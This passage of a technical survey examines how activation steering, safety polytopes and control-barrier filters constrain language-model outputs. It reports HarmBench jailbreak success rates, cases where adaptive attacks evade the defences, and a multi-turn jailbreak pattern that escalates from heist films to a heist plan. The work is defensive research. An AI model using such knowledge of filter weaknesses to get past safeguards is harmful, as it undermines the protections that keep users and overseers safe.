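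The example also reveals two misprints. An appendix to the 2026 version of LiSeCo restates the formula with ν(α_max) instead of ν⁻¹(α_max). As written, that formula would lower the score only to 0.525, a 63% probability of toxicity. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 2024 version's expression ln(1/α − 1), which was correct in 2024 because the probe vector pointed away from toxicity. With a vector that points towards the unwanted class, the expression has the wrong sign and would leave the state with a 90% probability of being in that class.

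### What other methods constrain

Other kinds of activation steering also solve "smallest change" problems, but with different constraints. Cheng and Amo Alonso work out one case by swapping the goal and the constraint, minimising the probe's toxicity score while keeping the length of the push within a budget. The solution is a push of fixed length directly against W. With a budget of 1, the state in the example moves by (−0.6, −0.8) and its score falls from 7 to 2, which still corresponds to an 88% probability of toxicity. A fixed push along the probe's direction is therefore optimal when limiting the disturbance matters most, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the safe set.

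Singh and colleagues show in *Representation Surgery* that constraining averages instead of individual states also gives a constant shift. When they require the two groups of hidden states to match in spread as well as average, the best map also rescales the states. For normally distributed states, this is the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the least total movement.

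Activation Transport (AcT) applies this idea to each coordinate separately. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) start by looking for the smallest change to the values from toxic texts that gives them the same distribution as the values from non-toxic texts. In one dimension, the solution is to sort both sets and map the smallest value in the toxic set to the smallest in the non-toxic set, the next to the next, and so on. AcT then fits a straight line to these pairs.

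Suppose one coordinate takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in toxic texts and 0, 0.5 and 1 in non-toxic ones. The fitted line sends a to 0.5a − 0.5, which matches all three pairs. AcT applies the same line to every text, so a non-toxic text with a value of 1 also moves to 0. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the full move AcT applies.

Both corrections have the form θ = Mx + β. In AcT, M is diagonal, so each coordinate changes independently. In LiSeCo, M = −WWᵀ/‖W‖², which combines all the coordinates into one score and changes the state only along W. More importantly, AcT's constraint applies to groups of texts, so AcT gives no guarantee for any individual state.

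AcT doesn't seem to need paired examples, because it creates the pairs by sorting and can use two unrelated collections of texts. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore seem mistaken in counting this need as an advantage of LiSeCo. AcT may even handle successive layers better. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the first layer's map, run the model with that map in place, and only then fit the next. LiSeCo trains its probes on the unmodified model, so after the first corrected layer the probes receive states unlike those in their training data.

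*ReFT* (2024) introduced LoReFT as a cheap alternative to fine-tuning. LoReFT learns a few directions, the rows of a matrix R, and a linear rule Ax + b for the values the state should have along them. Cheng and Amo Alonso show that its edit solves

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to R(x + θ) = Ax + b

and the solution is θ = Rᵀ(Ax + b − Rx), because the rows of R are perpendicular and have length one. LiSeCo's constraint is an inequality, while this one is an equation. Take R = (0.6, 0.8), the direction of W in the example, and a constant target of −0.44. At x = (1, 1) the edit is (−1.10, −1.47), exactly LiSeCo's correction. At x = (−1, −1), which is well inside the safe set with a score of −7, LiSeCo does nothing, but this edit drags the state up to the boundary.

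LoReFT normally learns its targets by training the model to predict the desired text, not from a safety probe. It edits only fixed positions at the start and end of the prompt. Its constraint always holds, but whether the text becomes safer depends entirely on the training.

### Control of the hidden states

Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish control from steering, and by their definitions LiSeCo controls the hidden states but only steers the text. The method meets its constraint every time. The 2024 version describes its control as holding "in probability", which refers to the probability that the probe assigns to toxicity, and the probe can be wrong.

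In their 2026 experiments, Cheng and Amo Alonso used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained probes for toxicity on about 24,000 online comments and probes for negative sentiment on a similar number of tweets and reviews. A third set of probes, trained on 1,600 texts, distinguished English from Spanish. Each probe used the hidden state of a text's last token.

Accuracy was at least 75% at most layers. It was highest in the middle layers, at about 90% for toxicity, above 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language. Accuracy levelled off at around the eighth layer, so LiSeCo corrects from there on. For toxicity in Llama, training on 250 texts gave nearly the same accuracy as training on 24,000.

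To test control, the researchers requested narrow ranges centred on values from 0.01 to 0.99. In every model and task, the corrected states fell within the requested range. The same probes defined the ranges and scored the results, so the test confirms that the code implements the algebra correctly but can't show that the probes detect toxicity.

### Steering of the text

Separate classifiers scored the text of the replies. In the first version's toxicity test, LiSeCo with a limit of 0.01 did about as well on Llama as the instruction-tuned model, which had extra training to follow requests. The comparison covered only the 25 to 37 prompts per model that led the uncontrolled model to write something toxic.

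The 2026 version compares LiSeCo, with a limit of 0.005, against AcT, ActAdd, and instruction-tuned models prompted to write harmless text. LiSeCo reduced negative sentiment about as well as AcT and better than the others. For toxicity, Cheng and Amo Alonso describe it only as competitive. Tighter limits led to fewer toxic and negative texts, but even the tightest didn't eliminate them.

ActAdd may have been a weak baseline, so AcT is the more informative comparison. ActAdd, a form of activation addition from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), takes its vector from only two prompts. Cheng and Amo Alonso used pairs such as "toxicity" and "kindness". They report that every strength of 1 or more produced strings of repeated tokens, yet the best setting they found had a strength of exactly 1.

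The clearest success was switching the output from English to Spanish. An automatic classifier rated the replies as Spanish with an average probability of 0.99 for Llama and Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, which often wrote several more English words before switching. More generally, LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted property, and Cheng and Amo Alonso recommend it more for prevention than for repair. The key-value cache may be part of the reason, since correcting the newest token doesn't erase what the model has stored about earlier ones.

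They also used the Spanish task to test which layers to correct. The table gives the average probability that the reply was Spanish.

| Layers corrected | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Middle only | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Last only | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| All before the eighth | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Eighth onwards | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
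| All | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Correcting every layer worked about as well as starting at the eighth, but it made the text from Llama and Mistral much less natural. In the main test, half the replies were Spanish without any correction. If this test used the same mix of prompts, most single-layer corrections achieved nothing.

The row for the last layer is the most worrying. The formula guarantees that the corrected state is on the Spanish side of that layer's probe, and no later layer can undo the correction, yet most replies were not in Spanish. The probe evidently separates the languages along a direction that has little influence on which word the model picks. Cheng and Amo Alonso say that the ablation results generalised to their other tasks, but they give figures only for this one.

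### A larger test on language choice

Michaelov and colleagues, who include one of LiSeCo's inventors, tested language switching on eight other models. They gave each model the start of a short story in English, Spanish, Hindi or Chinese and tried to make it write the ending in one of the other three, without asking for that language in the prompt. An ending counted as a success only if automatic checks found that it was in the right language, closer in meaning to a plausible reference ending than to an implausible one, and about as fluent as the model's normal writing in that language.

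The rival method added the difference between the two languages' average hidden states at one layer, which the researchers chose separately for each model. LiSeCo used the same setting for every model, correcting all layers with a limit of 10⁻⁸. It did better than the rival method on five of the eight models (BLOOM, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Tiny Aya) and worse on EuroLLM and Gemma 3, with no clear difference on Qwen 3.

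In practice, the limit of 10⁻⁸ sets how far past the boundary to push the activation. It can't be a literal probability, because Michaelov and colleagues trained the probes on 997 pairs of sentences, far too few to estimate a chance of one in a hundred million. LiSeCo needed such an extreme value, which suggests that the model's output doesn't change at the probe's boundary.

Michaelov and colleagues suspect that the probes also contributed to the failures. EuroLLM switched into English from any of the other languages, but from English it switched only into Spanish. A probe can separate two languages accurately without using the features that make the model write in one of them. A boundary between two languages also doesn't account for other languages, so the "Hindi" side of an English–Hindi probe may contain many states that lead to French. LiSeCo handles one two-way distinction at a time,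 and Cheng and Amo Alonso leave multiple classes and joint constraints to future work.

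## How are several safety constraints learned as a polytope?

One flat boundary may not be enough to separate threats, scams, bomb recipes and other harmful text from everything harmless. Chen and colleagues designed SaP (Safety Polytope) to learn several boundaries at once. Each boundary forms a flat side of the polytope, called a facet, and a hidden state counts as safe only if it is on the permitted side of every facet. The training examples are labeled only "safe" or "unsafe", so nobody has to decide in advance what each facet should detect.

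### The argument from constrained decision processes

A Markov decision process is a model of an agent that repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, actions can also incur costs. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, should earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total of each cost within a limit. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The model is the policy, and one cost might be the number of insults it writes.

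Chen and colleagues start from a 2024 result by Lindner and colleagues on learning safety constraints from examples. Suppose we have several safe policies, and every cost is a linear function of some features of the text. Averaging the features over everything each policy writes gives one point per policy, and every point between those points is also safe. For example, suppose policy A averages (0.2, 0.6), policy B averages (0.6, 0.2), and the limit is that the two features add up to at most 1. The midpoint (0.4, 0.4) is also within the limit, and a policy can reach it by flipping a coin before each reply to decide whether A or B writes it. The safe policies therefore span a region with flat sides in which every point is safe.

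Little of this proof applies to SaP, which tests single hidden states. The theorem is about averages over everything a policy writes, so a policy that insults one user in a thousand may still be within budget. The coin flip has no counterpart in SaP either, because no text corresponds to the midpoint of two hidden states. Two safe states can therefore have an unsafe one between them. Lindner's region is also cautious because it contains only mixtures of safe examples, while SaP fits a border between safe and unsafe examples that can admit unsafe states or exclude safe ones. The proof still gives a reason to try flat sides if harm is linear in the model's features. For that, Chen and colleagues rely on the linear representation hypothesis.

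### The training loss, term by term

Computing the region exactly is infeasible in thousands of dimensions. The running time of QuickHull, the algorithm Lindner and colleagues used, grows with the number of examples raised to half the number of dimensions, which is the 2,048th power for Llama2-7B. Chen and colleagues instead use the Convex Polytope Machine, a 2014 method by Kantchelian and colleagues that treats the task as classification and learns the facets by gradient descent.

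Let f be the vector of features that SaP computes from a hidden state. Facet k requires φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ, where training sets both the vector φₖ and the threshold ξₖ. The violation vₖ = φₖ·f − ξₖ is positive when the state is on the wrong side of that facet. Training minimises the sum of four terms:

for each safe example, [κ + vₖ]₊ added up over all facets k

for each unsafe example, [κ − v_z]₊ for its assigned facet z

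λ_f · ‖f‖₁², which keeps the features sparse

λ_φ · ‖φ‖², which keeps the facet vectors short

Here [a]₊ means a if a is positive and zero otherwise, and κ is a margin. A safe example adds nothing to the loss only if it is inside every facet by at least κ. With κ = 0.5, a safe example with violations of −0.2 and −0.7 still adds 0.3, because it is too close to the first facet. An unsafe example only has to break its assigned facet by κ. If its violations are 0.1 and −2 and it is assigned to the first facet, it adds 0.4, and the −2 has no effect. Without the penalty on the length of the facet vectors, training could reach any margin by multiplying every φ and ξ by a large number.

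The algorithm uses a heuristic to assign unsafe examples to facets. It first assigns each example to the facet the example violates most. If the examples are concentrated on too few facets, it picks one at random and tries moving it to another facet that it also violates. It keeps the move if this increases the entropy of the assignment, meaning that the examples are spread more evenly, and stops when the entropy reaches half its maximum. For 30 facets, this is about 2.5 bits, the entropy of an even spread over only five or six facets.

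For the attack experiments, Chen and colleagues trained on the layer-20 hidden state of every token in a reply and gave each token the label of the whole reply. Tran and colleagues later labeled tokens the same way.

### The concept encoder

The features f come from a small network that Chen and colleagues call the concept encoder. It multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix, adds a constant vector and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). The output has 16,384 numbers, compared with 4,096 in a hidden state of Llama2-7B. The encoder is meant to reduce polysemanticity, the tendency of one direction or unit to respond to several unrelated concepts. The sparsity penalty pushes most features to zero for any given text so that, ideally, each remaining one stands for a single concept.

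The encoder also changes the shape of the safe set. SaP's safe set is a polytope in feature space, but in hidden-state space it can bend or even split into separate pieces. Suppose the hidden state is a single number h and the two features are max(h, 0) and max(−h, 0). If a facet requires the features to add up to at least 1, then h = 2 and h = −2 satisfy it, but h = 0 does not. The limitation to linear boundaries that Tran and colleagues list for SaP therefore applies only in feature space.

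With 30 facets on Qwen2-1.5B, SaP has 25.7 million trainable parameters, about 98% of them in the encoder. Chen and colleagues also tested facets applied directly to the hidden states. The table gives attack success rates averaged over seven attacks.

| Model | No defence | Facets on hidden states | Facets on encoded features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.8% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 47.9% | 51.5% | 1.7% |
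| Qwen2-1.5B | 14.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

On Ministral, a true polytope of hidden states was no better than no defence. Its scores were the same in all five training runs, which suggests that the corrections hardly changed the text. The poor result may therefore be a failure of tuning rather than a limit of flat boundaries. On Qwen2, the encoder was unnecessary. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen2's smaller hidden states, with 1,536 numbers, may be easier to separate directly.

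### Correcting the state during generation

To generate each token, SaP runs the model up to layer 20 and checks the hidden state against every facet. If the state is inside the polytope, the model continues as usual. If it is outside, SaP searches for the nearest state inside, replaces the original with it and runs the remaining layers. SaP measures distance by summing the absolute changes in all coordinates, whereas LiSeCo uses straight-line distance.

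With several facets, correcting one violation can cause another. Take a two-dimensional state (x, y) without an encoder, and two facets:

ceiling: y ≤ 1

slope: 0.6x − 0.8y ≤ 0

The point (2, 2) violates the ceiling constraint, since 2 > 1, but satisfies the slope constraint, since 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4 < 0. The formula for a single boundary moves it straight down to (2, 1), which violates the slope constraint, since 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 > 0. Moving to the nearest point that satisfies the slope constraint gives (1.76, 1.32), which violates the ceiling constraint again. Alternating the two corrections brings the point ever closer to (1.33, 1), the corner where the two facets meet. Solving for both constraints together finds this corner directly, and it is the nearest safe point by either measure of distance.

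With the encoder in between, no simple formula gives the joint solution. Chen and colleagues approximate it with 100 steps of gradient descent on the sum of three terms: the distance moved, λ_unsafe times all the positive violations, and λ_safe times all the negative ones. This turns the constraints into penalties, so the corrected state may be outside the polytope. In the example, with λ_safe at zero, a λ_unsafe of 4 is enough to make (1.33, 1) the best point. With λ_unsafe at 0.25, the best point is (2, 2) itself, because moving down by one unit adds 1 to the sum and subtracts only 0.25. Chen and colleagues used 4 for Llama2 and 0.25 for Ministral. In SaP the facet vectors can have any length, so 0.25 may still be a strong penalty there, but the procedure does not guarantee that it is strong enough.

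The λ_safe term works against a minimal correction. A negative violation means the state is on the inner side of a facet, so minimising this term pushes the state further in. The weight λ_safe is zero for Ministral and tiny for Llama2, but it is 5,000 for Qwen2, where λ_unsafe is only 10. If the code follows the published formula, the Qwen2 version drives a flagged state deep into the polytope.

### Results against attacks

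Chen and colleagues tested SaP on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attack methods. The attacks include automatic searches for gibberish strings that make a model comply, jailbreak prompts written by people, and plain requests. For each model, they trained SaP on replies to the three most effective attacks, then tested it on eight HarmBench attacks and one adaptive attack that they kept out of training. The average attack success rate over all nine fell from 12.92% to 0.26% on Llama2-7B, from 55.77% to 3.25% on Ministral-8B and from 27.57% to 11.81% on Qwen2-1.5B.

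The Qwen2 average is misleading because it combines very different results. SaP cut the success rate of the eight HarmBench attacks to 0.8%, but the adaptive attack succeeded every time, with or without SaP.

A variant of SaP shows why. It uses the same polytope only to detect unsafe states, and replaces any token whose hidden state is outside it with "Sorry". On Qwen2, 90% of the adaptive attacks still succeeded against this variant, so the polytope usually failed to detect the harmful states. On Ministral, the variant stopped nearly all attacks, but accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, so the polytope must have flagged many harmless tokens. When SaP corrected those states instead, accuracy was 63.3%.

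### Two later re-runs

Tran and colleagues retrained SaP as a baseline for their method, BarrierSteer, and found it much weaker. They measured average attack success rates of 6.88% on Llama2, 23.91% on Ministral and 5.35% on Qwen2. The Qwen2 rate is lower than the original 11.81% only because they reported the adaptive attack separately. The table gives the rates without and with SaP.

| Model | Chen and colleagues, eight standard attacks | Tran and colleagues, nine standard attacks | Chen and colleagues, adaptive attack | Tran and colleagues, adaptive attack |
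|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.0% → 0.05% | 6.1% → 6.9% | 60% → 2% | 72% → 76% |
| Ministral-8B | 50.2% → 1.7% | 51.2% → 23.9% | 100% → 14% | 74% → 70% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 18.5% → 0.8% | 23.9% → 5.4% | 100% → 100% | 62% → 63% |

In the re-run, SaP had no benefit on Llama2 and no clear effect on the adaptive attack for any of the three models.

Tran and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of test cases. They trained on 320 harmful requests and tested on 80 different ones, whereas Chen and colleagues split the attack prompts 80 to 20, so a request for a particular poison could appear in both sets with different wording around it. If this explains the gap, SaP transfers well to new attacks on requests it was trained on but poorly to new requests, which would be a serious weakness in a deployed filter.

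But the two experiments differ in other ways too. Tran and colleagues changed λ_unsafe and set λ_safe to 0.0001 on every model, including Qwen2, where the original value was 5,000. On a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B, values of λ_unsafe from 1 to 20 gave success rates between 8.0% and 8.5%, so the setting hardly matters there, but they did not repeat this check on the other three. Only 3.6% of the tokens in their Llama2 data were labelled unsafe, against 54% for Ministral. This imbalance can't fully explain the Llama2 result, since BarrierSteer reached 1.28% with the same data. Nobody has rerun SaP with only the split changed, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from the unfamiliar requests.

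The other re-run gave even worse results. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal used SaP on Llama2-7B as a monitor that only flags text. It flagged all the unsafe completions, but also 99.5% of the safe ones. They also used SaP to steer models on prompts that otherwise led to offensive text. Steering made only 19% of Llama2's completions inoffensive, 12% of Qwen2's and 22% of Ministral's.

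Karnik and Bansal's SaP monitor flagged almost everything, so it had learned almost nothing, and the most likely cause is the training setup. They used SaP's default settings and took their labels from a classifier of offensive language trained on tweets, not from judgements of whether a reply helps with something harmful. Chen and colleagues had warned that SaP is sensitive to these settings, and their own best margins for Llama2 ranged from 0.5 to 20 depending on the category of harm. Their original Llama2 polytope did not flag nearly everything. Its "Sorry" variant reduced Llama2's MMLU accuracy only from 45.8% to 44.6%, although multiple-choice answers are short and give a detector few chances to make mistakes. The re-run is therefore weak evidence against polytopes in general, but good evidence that SaP needs careful tuning for each new dataset.

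### What individual facets respond to

To find out what the facets had learned, Chen and colleagues used BeaverTails, a dataset of about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs with labels for 14 categories of harm. They trained two polytopes of 50 facets, one with the encoder and one without, and didn't use the category labels in training. They then calculated the mutual information between each facet's violations and each category, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

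Without the encoder, single facets were informative about many categories. Facet 36 scored above 0.93 for eight of them. With the encoder, high scores were more often isolated. However, Chen and colleagues divided each category's scores by the highest score in that category, so every category has a facet with a score of 1, even if no facet is very informative about it. The scores can show which facet is most informative about a category, but not how informative that facet is.

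In another test, they masked the context around negative words in texts about child abuse and measured how much each facet's response changed. Facet 7 reacted most to descriptions of kidnapping, facet 22 to sexual content and facet 26 to bullying. A similar test on texts about terrorism found some facets that respond to one concept and others that respond to several. These examples cover only a few of the 50 facets, so they show that some facets are specialised but not how many.

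Many facets did nothing. Chen and colleagues report that training examples rarely violated them, and suspect that the loss function wastes capacity. The assignment rule probably contributes, since it is satisfied when examples are spread over the equivalent of five or six equally used facets out of 30. It also moves examples only to facets they already violate. If no unsafe example violates a facet, that facet gets no new examples, and only safe examples affect it, pushing it further away.

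### How many facets are enough?

In the attack tests, adding facets helped up to a point. The average success rate of seven attacks on Llama2 fell below 0.1% with 20 facets, while Ministral and Qwen2 improved until about 30. Extra facets improved classification much less. When Chen and colleagues trained on all of BeaverTails, a single facet on the encoded features was 81.2% accurate for Llama2, and their chosen polytope was 82.2% accurate. The gain was 2.0 percentage points for Ministral and 0.8 for Qwen2.

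*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* found in July 2026 that two facets are usually enough for one category of harm. The researchers trained a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category. When the facets started from random directions, the best number on Qwen2-1.5B ranged from 5 to 25, depending on the category, but many of those facets were duplicates. For discrimination and violence, adding facets made each unsafe text violate more of them, but accuracy stayed about the same.

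The researchers then replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that must also reconstruct the hidden state from its sparse features. They grouped the features of the unsafe texts into clusters and started with one facet pointing at each cluster. They chose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which is high when clusters are tight and far apart. This gave two facets for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B and for 10 of 14 on Qwen2. On Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy was 95% to 99% in the 13 categories with results.

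This finding is limited because a silhouette score requires at least two clusters, so the procedure could not have chosen a single facet. On Qwen2, where the new method can be compared with random starting directions, it was less accurate in nine categories and more accurate in four. For child abuse, it reached 83.3%, compared with 93.1% for five facets with a random start. The number of facets also grows when categories are combined. A model for all 14 categories used 36 facets, slightly more than the 20 to 30 that Chen and colleagues needed against attacks.

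The same researchers tried replacing the flat facets with cones. Each cone encloses unsafe states around an axis, and a state is safe if it is outside every cone. A cone that opens to 90 degrees on each side of its axis is a half-space, so flat facets are a special case of cones. In the combined model, cones were 95.6% accurate and flat facets 94.0%. Part of this difference may come from scaling, because training gave all cone axes the same length but let the lengths of the facet vectors vary more than threefold. By the end of training, a quarter of the cones had become half-spaces.

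All these accuracies come from ordinary test data, without attacks or steering. The hidden states came from the last layer of each model, where classification works well but LiSeCo's corrections barely affected the choice of language. In its only trial as a filter, on 482 prompts to Qwen2, the polytope raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% but lowered the share of helpful requests allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

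## How is a barrier condition enforced token by token or turn by turn?

LiSeCo and SaP change hidden states, which the rest of the model then turns into words. CBF-LLM and the neural barrier function for dialogues leave the hidden states unchanged. CBF-LLM deletes candidate tokens that would make the text violate the stepwise barrier condition. The neural barrier function works on whole messages and can block a user's question before it reaches the model.

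### Filtering tokens by a text score

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, take the text so far, prompt included, as the state x. A separate classifier gives the text a score b(x), which serves as the barrier function. Their goal was positive-sounding text, so they used a RoBERTa model (a small language model, here trained to recognise the sentiment of tweets). It divides its probability between "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and the score is

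b(x) = p(positive) − max(p(neutral), p(negative))

A text rated 60% positive, 30% neutral and 10% negative therefore scores 0.3. A candidate token t may stay if

b(x + t) ≥ (1 − γ) · b(x)

where x + t is the text with t appended. This is the same condition that slowed the cart. Miyaoka and Inoue write α for this γ in 2024 and use γ for 1 − α in their 2025 version, but all settings below follow the formula above.

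At each step, the language model computes its next-token probabilities as usual. The filter then goes down the list from the most likely token, appends each one to the text and runs the classifier on the result. It stops when 30 tokens have passed the classifier, sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining 30 probabilities so that they add up to one, and samples from them. Each step therefore takes 30 classifier runs plus one for each rejected token.

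Suppose the text so far is "Thanks for the draft. It is", with a score of 0.4, and γ = 0.25. The next score must be at least 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. Suppose also that the vocabulary has only four tokens and the filter scores them all. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Original probability | Score with token added | New probability, γ = 0.25 | New probability, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
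| long | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.375 |
| bad | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| clear | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

With γ = 0.25, the filter keeps "good" and "clear". Their probabilities added up to 0.5, so rescaling doubles each one. The filter removes "long" because it would lower the score too much in one step, even though the text would still count as positive. At γ = 1, the new score only has to be non-negative, so the filter is a plain blocklist. At γ = 0, the strictest setting, the score may never fall, so the filter keeps only "good".

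*Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) proves that no other distribution over the surviving tokens has a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original than the rescaled one. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If Z is the original total probability of the surviving tokens, the divergence of any permitted distribution from the original is ln(1/Z) plus its divergence from the rescaled distribution. The second term is zero only for the rescaled distribution, so the minimum divergence is ln(1/Z). In the example, this is ln(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69 for γ = 0.25 and ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 for the blocklist. The theorem covers the full vocabulary, but stopping at 30 surviving tokens also discards some permitted tokens, as ordinary top-k sampling does.

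### When no token survives

Neither version of the algorithm has a fallback for when too few tokens pass. The loop runs until 30 tokens have passed, so it runs out of tokens if fewer than 30 in the whole vocabulary can pass. If none can, every probability is zero and the rescaling divides by zero. In that case, b is not a control barrier function. Miyaoka and Inoue don't prove that their classifier always lets at least one token pass.

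The barrier condition is most restrictive when γ is small and the score is already high. At b = 0.98 and γ = 0, only tokens that keep the text at least that positive can pass. A blocklist is too restrictive when a text starts out negative. At b = −0.4, it allows only a token that makes the whole text acceptable in one step, whereas γ = 0.25 requires only a score of −0.3 or better, so the text can recover over several tokens.

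When no token satisfies the constraint, a designer could end the reply or substitute a refusal. Miyaoka and Inoue also mention relaxing the constraint so that the sampled token only has to satisfy it with a chosen probability below one. *RBCBF*, a later method that also acts during decoding, goes back to an earlier point in the text and changes the token probabilities from there. This makes sense if the mistake happened several tokens earlier.

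### How much the token filter changed

In the 2024 experiment, Miyaoka and Inoue used Llama-3-8B to generate 100 samples of up to 30 new tokens from a single prompt, "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but". The blocklist rejected an average of 210 candidates per text, compared with 138 at γ = 0.8 and 162 at γ = 0.3. Including the candidates that passed, the classifier ran about 35 to 37 times for each token of output. The blocklist probably rejected more because it often accepted tokens that left the score just above zero, where many of the next candidates would push it below.

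For the 2025 experiment, Miyaoka and Inoue chose 50 five-token openings of Reddit comments. The classifier rated every opening as positive but Llama's unfiltered continuation of each as not positive. GPT-5-mini then graded the filtered texts for naturalness and positiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
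| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 1 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.8 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.4 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 0 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

Values of γ between 0 and 1, which are the reason to use a barrier, did no better than the blocklist. Of the four tested, some scored higher than the blocklist on positiveness and some lower, and two rejected more tokens. Only γ = 0 made the text much more positive, and one sample at that setting ended in a string of hashtags such as "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". Miyaoka and Inoue conclude that an intermediate setting is better than the blocklist, but they mistake the strictest setting, γ = 0, for the blocklist, which by their own formula is γ = 1.

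### What a guarantee on a text score covers

If the opening text has a score of at least zero and at least one token passes the filter at every step, the score never becomes negative. This holds for every sample because the model can only draw tokens that have already passed. The filter also needs no model of the dynamics, because it can append each candidate token and score the result. Hidden-state methods such as *BarrierSteer* cannot do this because they act before the model samples the next token.

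The guarantee depends on the classifier's accuracy. In the 2024 experiment, Miyaoka and Inoue counted as positive a text that passed the blocklist but included the words "The world is too great and your work is too tiny", addressed to the researcher. In 2025, GPT-5-mini rated the filtered texts below 0.4 for positiveness on average at every setting except γ = 0. The grading instructions emphasise how often positive words appear, so some of these texts may have been bland rather than negative.

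Scoring unfinished text causes errors. The RoBERTa model learned from complete texts, and a fragment like "It is a" has no sentiment to detect. The filter can also reject a sentence that starts negatively but ends positively, such as Miyaoka and Inoue's example, "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" For this reason, their 2025 version includes a variant that scores several tokens at a time.

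The barrier condition also guarantees less and less as the text gets longer. With γ = 0.3, a barrier value that starts at 0.8 may fall to 0.8 × 0.7³⁰, or about 0.00002, after 30 tokens. Singh and colleagues criticise existing CBF filters for language models because a trajectory that counts as safe can come arbitrarily close to the threshold, leaving no room for modelling errors.

Neither experiment involved harmful requests or attacks. *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*, a follow-up by Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka from the same university, uses the filter to keep a chatbot on its assigned topic.

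### A barrier for whole conversations

Jailbreaks that unfold over several messages are the subject of work by Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*. One of their examples starts with the appeal of heist movies, moves on to the plots of famous ones and ends with a request for a plan to carry out a heist. Each time step is one turn. A pretrained embedding model converts the user's question into a vector u and the chatbot's reply into a vector z. Two small neural networks, f and g, then describe the conversation:

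xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

zₖ = g(xₖ, uₖ)

The state x is a vector of 768 numbers that starts at zero. Hu and colleagues train both networks together so that g's output matches the embeddings of real replies, but f doesn't take those replies as input. So two conversations with the same questions have the same state, even if one chatbot refused every question and the other answered them all. Hu and colleagues justify this by assuming that the same questions lead to consistent replies.

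A third network takes the current state and the new question, and predicts how GPT-4o would grade the coming reply on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is harmful. The risk is

r = p(5) − the largest of p(1), p(2), p(3) and p(4)

If the predicted probabilities for grades 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.45, then r = 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10. Low values of r are good, unlike low values of b.

The neural barrier function is the highest risk that any plausible next question could produce from the current state, plus a margin η. A state is in the safe set if this value is negative. Every plausible question has to be safe because the user chooses the input, whereas in an ordinary CBF the controller chooses it and needs only one good input. Hu and colleagues prove that if the barrier is negative at every turn, and would also be negative after any plausible question, the chatbot never gives a harmful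 reply. The proof assumes that the networks predict the grades and the next states correctly.

Nobody can compute the maximum over all plausible questions. In training, Hu and colleagues replace it with the question the attacker asked, assuming it was the worst one available. The deployed filter calculates r only for the user's latest question and blocks it if r + η is zero or more. The filter is therefore a classifier that takes the history of questions into account, and it never checks whether the state is in the safe set.

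The barrier still affects training. Hu and colleagues used four attack methods on GPT-3.5-turbo and collected 5,327 conversations, of which 2,254 ended in a successful jailbreak. The risk network is trained to learn the grades, with a penalty when the risk is positive in a state that should be safe. A second penalty, the invariance loss, applies the same test to the state that f predicts for the next turn. It leaves out the last three turns, when it may already be too late to prevent a jailbreak. Removing the invariance loss raised the average success rate of three attacks at η = 0 from 41% to 55% on GPT-3.5-turbo, and from 26% to 33% on Llama-3-8B. This is good evidence that testing the predicted next state during training helps.

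### Results of the dialogue barrier

The main test used 200 harmful goals from HarmBench and up to eight turns per attack. The table shows the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks, and MMLU accuracy with every blocked question counted as wrong.

| Model | Attack success: no filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 | MMLU: no filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.3% | 40.7% | 21.7% | 67.8% | 66.2% | 47.9% |
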